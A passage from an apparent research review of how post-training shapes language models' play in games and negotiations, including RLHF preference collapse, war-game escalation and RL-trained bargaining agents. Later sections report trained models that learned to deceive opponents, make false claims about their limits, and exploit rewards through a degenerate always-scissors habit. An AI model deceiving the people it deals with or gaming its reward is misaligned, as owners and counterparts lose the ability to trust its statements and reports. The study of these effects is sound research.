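| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with fixed payoffs | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in multi-round games but lost most of those in one-shot games and lotteries. The prompt format doesn't explain their advantage, since they still won about five times as often when both models received the same plain text. The comparisons aren't independent, because many models share training data and all of them predicted the same decisions. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the direction of the result is fairly secure.

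In the first round, before the players had any history, post-trained models won more comparisons than base models in bargaining (61 to 32), price negotiation (39 to 33) and trusting a seller (30 to 23). Only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won more comparisons in all three games, by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 respectively.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in those games also followed the equilibrium fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62), so the shift made the models better at predicting them. It made the models worse at predicting choices in games with several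 rounds, where people retaliate, reciprocate and respond to reputations.

If a model used such predictions to choose its offers, the error could substantially reduce its payoff. Suppose it has one chance to propose a split of 100, and both sides get nothing if the other person refuses. A textbook responder accepts any positive amount. If the model predicts a 90% chance of acceptance when it keeps 70 and offers 30, its expected payoff is 63. But if only half of people accept, it gets 35 on average. An even split that 95% of people accept would earn an average of 47.5.

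The study measured only predictions, so it doesn't show that models make this mistake when they play. The models couldn't reason before predicting, whereas a model that negotiates can. They also predicted only people's behavior. Another post-trained model may behave more like the textbook, and the same shift could then make predictions about it more accurate.

The results also don't show which models were better calibrated, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level or spread of the predictions. Suppose people accept one kind of offer 60% of the time and another, equally common kind 90% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a correlation of about 0.35 with individual decisions, and so does a model that predicts 99% and 99.9%. The base models were better at distinguishing decisions where people were more likely to accept from those where they were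 less likely to. The study also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, since most of its post-trained models had received both instruction tuning and preference training.

### How reward training can narrow behaviour

The standard RLHF objective helps explain how training can make a model favour one kind of response much more strongly than the raters do. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_0$:

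$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a conciliatory reply and a firm reply equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the conciliatory one. In the standard reward model, the odds of a preference equal $e$ raised to the gap in reward, so this gap satisfies $e^{r_A - r_B} = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. After training, the odds of a conciliatory reply are

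$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(e^{r_A-r_B}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the model is conciliatory 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it is conciliatory 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this shift from a modest majority to almost uniform behaviour "preference collapse". DPO aims for the same solution, so it can have the same effect.

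The formula describes the best solution, which real training may not reach. Even at that solution, some variety can remain, because if two replies have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model.

Experiments outside games show some narrowing. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compared a Tülu model before and after RLVR on competition maths problems. The model after RLVR was more likely to find a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts at a problem, but the model before RLVR was more likely to do so in 256. This suggests that RLVR had made some useful but unusual answers rarer.

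The trained model may still give the rarer answers when asked for several at once. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B to give one diagnosis for a set of symptoms. When they sampled three separate replies, about 62% of the diagnoses were distinct. When they asked the same model for three diagnoses in one reply, 99% were distinct, and slightly more of them were correct.

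### When predictability can be exploited

Narrow behaviour is harmless if one move is best whatever the opponent does, but it becomes a weakness when the best strategy is to choose randomly among several moves and the opponent can learn which ones the model favours.

In a simplified poker game, the pot holds 100 chips and the model has the winning hand half the time. The model can bet 100 chips or check, and the opponent can only call or fold. At equilibrium, the model bets all its winning hands and bluffs with half of its losing hands. One bet in three is then a bluff, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, and the model wins 75 chips on average.

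Now suppose raters disliked deception and training removed the bluffs. An opponent who notices will fold to every bet. The model then wins the pot only when it has the winning hand, for an average of 50 chips, so its exploitability is 25 chips per hand. Against an opponent who doesn't notice and always calls, the model wins 200 chips on half the hands, for an average of 100, which is more than it wins at equilibrium.

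It isn't clear that post-training has this effect on bluffing in practice. The finished models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested differed widely in how often they bluffed, so human feedback doesn't suppress bluffing in every model. A model may also be predictable just because it is run at a temperature of zero.

### Did RLHF restrain GPT-5.2?

Payne hypothesizes that raters reward replies that seem harmless, so a model may learn to avoid escalation for its own sake, even in a game where escalation would help it win. He thinks training on these ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that pressure could overcome, rather than an absolute ban.

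The best evidence is that GPT-5.2 held back when it seemed to understand the cost. In one open-ended game, it wrote that its opponent might read restraint as weakness, then chose restraint anyway. In another, it described its aim as recovering territory without escalating to nuclear use. Ignorance of the opponent's strategy doesn't explain these choices. When GPT-5.2 did choose nuclear strikes, it described them as limited to military targets, whereas Gemini explicitly threatened the other side's population.

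A fixed threshold can also explain why a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Suppose the model escalates only if that raises its chance of winning by more than some amount $k$. In the middle of a long game, waiting one more turn may seem to barely lower its chance of winning, so it waits every time and slowly loses. On the last turn, when it is behind, waiting means certain defeat, so escalating raises its chance of winning by more than the same $k$.

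But escalating on the last turn was good play in this game even for a model with no trained restraint. GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games is what needs explaining. Payne had no access to the model's training or to any earlier version, and he acknowledges that the base model could be responsible for the restraint. Each deadline also came with its own scenario, so the prompts may explain the size of the change better than any threshold does.

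The other models are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Anthropic and Google also train their models on feedback, yet Claude took an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 86% of its games, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2. Claude also never chose all-out nuclear war, so stopping just short of it is not unique to GPT-5.2. Human feedback might still explain the difference if OpenAI's raters rewarded restraint more strongly than Anthropic's did, but then the cause would be the raters' preferences, not RLHF in general.

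Payne has published the game's code, so researchers could run the same scenario with and without a deadline on open models before and after preference training. If his hypothesis is right, preference training should reduce escalation in games without a deadline, and adding a deadline should remove much of that reduction. Small open models may play too erratically for the results to be good evidence about GPT-5.2.

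### What rival explanations predict

Human feedback could cause failures in ways other than through a preference for restraint, and some explanations don't involve human feedback at all. These explanations overlap, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded agreeableness | Models concede and cooperate more after preference training, whoever the opponent is |
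| Training narrowed the range of outputs | Models vary their moves less after training, and lose more to opponents who learn their habits |
| Training scored one reply at a time | Models do well in a first round or one-shot game and worse as the game continues |
| Models don't act on what they infer | Beliefs are accurate but moves are poor, and better information doesn't help |
| Models lack skill | Base models play at least as badly, and practice at games helps |
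| The prompt or role shapes behaviour | The same model plays differently when only the wording changes |

Agreeableness does not explain the evidence on repeated play. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the last stage of training raised contributions in one-shot public goods games by 8.6 points but had almost no effect after forty rounds of history. In the donation game, it slightly lowered cooperation in both settings. Agreeableness may still matter in conversation, where a model responds to a person's objection rather than a table of payoffs. Even there, whether training makes a model more or less agreeable depends on what developers reward, since Tan and colleagues used DPO to make a model refuse almost every correction.

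Scoring one reply at a time fits the evidence better. Most reward models judge a single reply, so training gives a model little credit for a concession that helps it five turns later. This fits the finding that post-trained models lose their advantage in prediction after the first round. It also fits results from the volunteer's dilemma, where the last stage of training raised volunteering by 2.7 points in one-shot games but lowered it by 7.3 points in repeated ones. The difference moved in the same direction in all seven model families. However, most of the change in repeated play was already present after instruction tuning, when the models had only imitated examples, so a reward for single replies can't have caused that part.

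The car negotiations and the probes of models' internal activity showed a gap between what models infer and how they act, but there is little evidence that reinforcement learning created it. Gumaan describes earlier work by Schmied and colleagues (2025), who found the gap in simple decision tasks and in noughts and crosses. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

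Lack of skill is the simplest explanation, and it has direct support. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three social games, then tested it against Gemma-3-27B on three others. Qwen3-4B won 38.6% of the unfamiliar games before this training, 39.7% after imitating examples and 54.4% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). More reinforcement learning should not have helped if reinforcement learning itself made models bad at strategy. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) illustrates what a model might learn. In a game where players moved in turn, a model trained by reinforcement learning worked backwards through the possible moves, while the version trained only on examples discussed the payoffs informally.

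But a lack of skill can't explain every result. Payne interprets GPT-5.2 as knowing the right move and still holding back.

Prompts and roles clearly affect play, but their effect can depend on training. Liu and colleagues gave each version of a model the same record of a game about sharing a limited resource, then said either that this was the last round or that another round was very likely. The second message raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 points after instruction tuning and 25 points after the last stage of training. Because wording had a larger effect on models with more training, the difference measured between two versions can depend on the prompt.

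Of the possible explanations, narrowed output has the clearest mathematical support but the least direct evidence from games. Researchers could test it with OLMo and Tülu, which both have public versions from before and after each training stage. Piche and colleagues have shown that a small model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent, so training a new exploiter against each version, with the same prompts and temperature, would show whether a particular stage made the model easier to beat.

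## Does training on games remove the failures?

If models play long games badly because their training scored one reply at a time, then basing the reward on the outcome of a complete game or negotiation should help. Advantage Alignment, described earlier, is one version of this approach. Four studies from 2026 applied it to bargaining and to games in which the players talk first.

### Spreading credit over a conversation

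When a reward model scores a single reply, the score applies to that reply alone. A six-turn negotiation gets one score for all six messages, some of which may have been good and others bad, so the training method needs a way to assign credit to each message.

The simplest method is to give every message in a negotiation the same credit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO this way, comparing eight negotiations over the same item with the same private limits. A foolish message in a successful negotiation therefore becomes more likely too. Over thousands of negotiations, this should partly correct itself, because foolish messages appear more often in negotiations that end badly.

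*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) assigns credit more precisely. It runs a conversation to a chosen turn and makes eight copies. The model writes a different reply in each copy, and all eight conversations continue to the end. The copies share the same history, so differences in their outcomes come from the new reply and whatever followed it. The update changes only the probability of that reply. Chance in the later turns still affects the outcomes, and the method has to play out eight conversations to evaluate the replies at one turn.

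### One negotiation and its reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer. In one of their examples, the product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget $B$ is $56 and the seller's cost $C$ is $23.24, and neither side knows the other's figure. On each turn, the buyer writes private reasoning, a message and a formal action such as an offer of $10. If they agree on a price $P$, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus:

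$$R = \frac{B - P}{B - C}$$

Before training, the buyer opened at $50. The seller asked for $60, and the buyer immediately offered its whole budget of $56, which earns a reward of 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne for $30. The reward was $26/32.76$, or 0.79.

A negotiation without a deal also scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. Suppose three attempts at this purchase end in deals at $30, $45 and $56, and a fourth ends without a deal. Their rewards are 0.79, 0.34, 0 and 0, which average 0.28. Training makes the first attempt's messages much more likely and the second's slightly more likely. It discourages the last two equally, although the buyer got the cologne in the third.

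The buyer and seller both started as Qwen3-30B, an instruction-tuned model, and only the buyer was trained. It first learned to open with much lower offers, and the seller often refused to deal. After about 20 updates, it raised its offers and closed more deals. From about the 30th update, it lowered its opening offers again but still reached agreement in around 90% of negotiations. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to persuasion, but the buyer may also have learned how low a price this particular seller would accept.

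The table shows tests on 128 new products, including some against GPT-5.4, a seller it had never met.

| Buyer | Seller | Deals | Buyer's share of surplus in deals | Broke budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | 24% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-30B | 91.8% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | GPT-5.4 | 60.5% | 4% | 32.4% |
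| Qwen3-30B, after training | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 41% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 18% | 0% |

The trained buyer kept much of its skill against the stronger seller, though the paper slightly overstates how much. It reports an average reward of 0.408, but a quarter of those negotiations ended without a deal and should count as 0, so the average is at most about 0.31. GPT-5.4's average becomes 0.17 on the same basis, so the trained buyer still did nearly twice as well.

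Liu and colleagues also tested the trained buyer against sellers told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. It outscored the untrained models each time. Its reported reward of 0.695 against the begging seller is again too high, because a deal rate of 76.6% limits the reward to about 0.54. All these sellers were the same model the buyer had trained against, with a different prompt.

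### A bias towards closing deals

Bergemann and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models against GPT-4.1, with the roles of buyer and seller assigned at random. Afterwards the models played GPT-4.1 again and o3-mini, which they had not played in training. In each pairing, a profitable deal was possible in 400 negotiations and impossible in another 400. In the table, the first figure in each cell is against GPT-4.1 and the second is against o3-mini.

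| Measure | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus in deals | 22.4%, 11.2% | 40.8%, 36.1% | 20.4%, 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate when a profitable deal existed | 97.3%, 94.5% | 49.3%, 41.0% | 99.0%, 95.5% |
| 8B seller's loss-making sales when none existed | 4.0%, 4.0% | 0.5%, 0.25% | 4.0%, 6.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, but it also made the 14B seller miss more than half of the deals it could have made. Reinforcement learning restored those deals but reversed most of the gains from imitation. Surplus shares fell back to roughly their original level, and the 8B seller went back to selling at a loss, which the 14B seller almost never did at any stage.

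Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. The model earns up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, plus its share of the surplus if there is a deal. It earns nothing for the second part if it walks away or makes a deal at a loss.

| Outcome | Owner's gain | Reward for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sells for 65 to a buyer who would pay 100 | +5 | 0.125 |
| Walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Sells for 50 to a buyer who would pay no more | −10 | 0 |

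Under this reward, accepting an offer never scores worse than walking away and often scores better. The seller knows its own cost and could refuse the third deal, but it gains nothing by checking the offer against that cost. The consistency score doesn't correct this, because it only penalises a model for accepting or proposing worse terms than those it has already rejected.

This explains the sales at a loss better than it explains the smaller share of surplus. Scoring 0 for no deal is reasonable when a profitable deal exists, since the owner gains nothing from a failed sale. A seller that could earn 0.75 by holding out for 90 should refuse 65 whenever its chance of getting 90 is above one in six. A model that seeks the highest reward would therefore accept a smaller surplus per deal only if it closed enough extra deals to make up for it.

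The 14B seller did make up for it. Counting failed negotiations as zero, its average share of the available surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from at most about 0.34 after imitation to 0.40 after reinforcement learning. But the 8B buyer's share fell from 0.28 to at most 0.20, even if every negotiation ended in a deal. Reinforcement learning lowered the buyer's average surplus, which it was supposed to raise, so a reward of zero for no deal can't be the whole explanation. The points for valid commands and consistent offers may have favoured short negotiations with fewer chances to make a mistake, or the training may have worked badly.

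Bergemann and colleagues propose three changes, none of which they tested. The first is a penalty for any deal beyond the model's limit, so that walking away scores better than losing money. The second is training against varied opponents, including earlier versions of the model itself. The third is training in stages, so that the model learns to respect its limit before it learns to seek surplus.

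The buyer that learned to bargain for cologne provides some indirect evidence that a penalty helps. Its reward was also 0 for no deal, but it was −1 for breaking the budget. After training, the buyer rarely broke its budget and took far more of the surplus. The two studies used different models, opponents and training stages, so the penalty may not explain the difference in results.

### One seller and several buyers

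The same research group then trained a Qwen3-30B seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The seller negotiates privately with three buyers but can send only seven messages in total, and no more than three to any one buyer. It has to work out who can pay most while leaving enough messages to bargain with that buyer. All three buyers are copies of a buyer from the earlier study, and they open with similar low offers that hide their budgets.

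The reward is the seller's profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. Failing to reach a deal scores 0, and offering to sell below cost scores −1.

A bias towards closing deals appeared here too, but it was temporary. In the first 12 updates, the seller learned not to sell below cost. Over the next 18, its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62% while its prices stayed close to cost. It learned to compare the buyers and hold out for higher prices only after that. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after 30 updates, they would have had a seller that closed many poor deals. Bergemann and colleagues' models may have been at a similar stage, although their paper offers no direct evidence of this.

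The finished seller then faced three buyers of the kind it had trained with, and a separate test with five buyers.

| Seller | Reward, three buyers | Deals | Deals made with the richest buyer | Reward, five buyers | Deals | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | −0.15 | 35.5% | 57% | 0.06 | 73.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 0.58 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 0.54 | 70.7% | 71% |
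| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.12 | 68.0% | 38% | 0.40 | 95.1% | 47% |

With five buyers, the trained seller's lead over GPT-5.1 was much smaller. In this test the buyers could choose their own opening offers, and the richest buyer made the highest one 63.7% of the time, so the problem was easier for an untrained model. The trained seller now closed fewer deals than GPT-5.1 but made more profit on each. That suits an owner who can wait for another buyer, but perhaps not one who has to sell quickly.

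The five buyers, which Liu and colleagues describe as a diverse pool, all came from three points in a single training run. One of those points supplied the buyer the seller had trained against. The test changes the number of buyers, their budgets and their opening offers, but it gives little evidence of how the seller would do against a different kind of buyer.

### Better results without better beliefs

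In GameTalk, a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters learned to beat a fixed copy of itself in three games. In rock-paper-scissors, the players could talk before choosing. In a pricing game, two firms talked and set prices over five rounds, and the firm with the lower price made all the sales. In the third game, a buyer and a seller had to agree on both a quantity and a price. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO, both using the branching method, with STaR, a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its own most successful conversations.

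| Training | Rock-paper-scissors wins | Pricing score (0.5 is perfect cooperation) | Bargaining power (0.5 is even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73.4% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 70.8% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51.1% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

These rewards depended on the game's result, on how natural the model sounded, and on whether it moved the opponent into a position it could exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the model can create such a position by saying things that make the opponent favour one move, like the rock-heavy player in the earlier example.

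Rewarding influence worked much better than rewarding accurate beliefs. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues tested both in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the trained model could not play paper. The model won 17% of games before training and 42% after training on results alone. Adding a reward for influence raised this to 56%. Adding a reward for predicting the opponent's move instead made the predictions more accurate, but the model won only 21% of games.

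In the main experiment, the model's predictions of its opponent's moves often got worse as its results improved. The researchers asked the model for the probability of each opposing move and measured how far its answer was from the opponent's actual probabilities. In the pricing game, this error (a KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) rose from 1.43 to 1.65 under DPO, the training method that earned the most. In rock-paper-scissors, it rose slightly under GRPO and fell slightly under DPO. The model gave these predictions without reasoning first, so they may not match the beliefs it acted on. Even so, training a model to win doesn't ensure that it can say what its opponent will do.

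The model can also win by becoming easier to exploit. In another run of the restricted game, the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained model then won 58% of its games by playing scissors every time and largely ignoring the conversation. An opponent who noticed would play rock and win every game, but the fixed copy never adapted, so nothing in training discouraged the habit.

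### Deception and other side effects

The most successful model in the pricing game learned to deceive. It argued for high prices that would benefit both firms, then set a lower price. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and the firms sell $50 - p$ units at a price of $p$. If both charge 30, they share a profit of 400. If one agrees to 30 but charges 29, it earns 399 and the other earns nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, the best models hinted at one move and played another. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues found both behaviors by reading conversations and did not report how common they were.

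The trained bargainers made false claims too. In the cologne negotiation, the buyer told the seller "I can go no higher" at $30, when its budget was $56. The trained seller, which had paid $18.75 for an item, told one buyer "I cannot go below $34.99" and later sold the same item to another for $32.50. Such bluffs are common in human bargaining, and many owners would want their agent to use them. The rewards in these studies depended only on the deal and on following the rules, so a false claim that lowered the price scored as well as an honest argument that did the same. Neither study counted false claims before and after training, so we can't tell whether training made them more common.

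Aggressive bargaining increased, at least in opening offers, but that isn't a fault by itself. When Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of five untrained models, o3 opened at about three times its cost as a seller and still had the highest deal rate as both buyer and seller. It also pushed weaker opponents into bad deals. When no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations. The Qwen models did not learn to push opponents into such deals, and their opponents' loss-making deals stayed near zero throughout training.

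### What carries over

All three bargaining studies tested their models on new products, and two also tested them against a clearly different opponent. GameTalk used only the fixed copy. What the models of Bergemann and colleagues learned by imitation carried over to bargaining with o3-mini, but they lost most of it after reinforcement learning, as they did against GPT-4.1. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues did well against GPT-5.4, which is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a model more than the weaknesses of a single opponent.

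None of the four studies tested a trained model on a different game. In earlier work, practice at three social games improved Qwen3-4B's play at three others, which suggests that some skill can transfer. The four studies also didn't test their models against humans, who may refuse an insulting opening offer or remember a broken promise. Nor did they train an opponent to exploit the finished model, so a model with a high score may still have a weakness like always playing scissors.

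The studies also provide little evidence about calibration. Only GameTalk measured a model's beliefs, which were predictions of the opponent's next move, and no study compared models' confidence of winning with their results. A reward based on price, like a right-or-wrong reward, does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. Adding a proper scoring rule, as RLCR does on plain questions, might help, though the GameTalk result suggests it could also lower the win rate.

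The four studies also did not report whether the trained models stayed helpful and honest in ordinary conversation. A model that learned to misstate its limit to a seller might do the same to its owner, or it might bluff only when bargaining. Researchers could test this by asking each model the same questions about its past actions and private limits before and after training, with the owner asking in some conversations and an opponent in others.

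### Does improvement reveal the cause?

Bergemann and colleagues attribute models' bargaining failures to earlier training that rewards fluency and agreeableness, and Liu and colleagues attribute them to human feedback that rewards politeness. Their results show that training with a different reward can remove these failures, but they don't show that the earlier rewards caused them. The models may instead have lacked practice at bargaining, which would explain the results equally well.

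The behavior of sellers not trained on the multi-buyer market game is also hard to explain by post-training in general. Llama 3.3 70B broke its cost limit in 35.9% of negotiations with three buyers, while GPT-5.1 with high reasoning never did, and both are post-trained. A fairer test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same game training. If human feedback caused the failures, the base model should start with fewer of them or lose them sooner.

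The clearest causal evidence in these studies is about the effect of the new training. After imitation training, the 8B seller made 1 loss-making sale to o3-mini in 400 negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it made 26. The two versions differ only in reinforcement learning, and the increase is far too large to be explained by chance variation between negotiations. The original model had made 16 such sales, so reinforcement learning mostly brought back a fault that imitation had removed. The 14B seller was trained with the same kind of reward but showed no such rise, so the effect of a badly designed reward also depends on the model.
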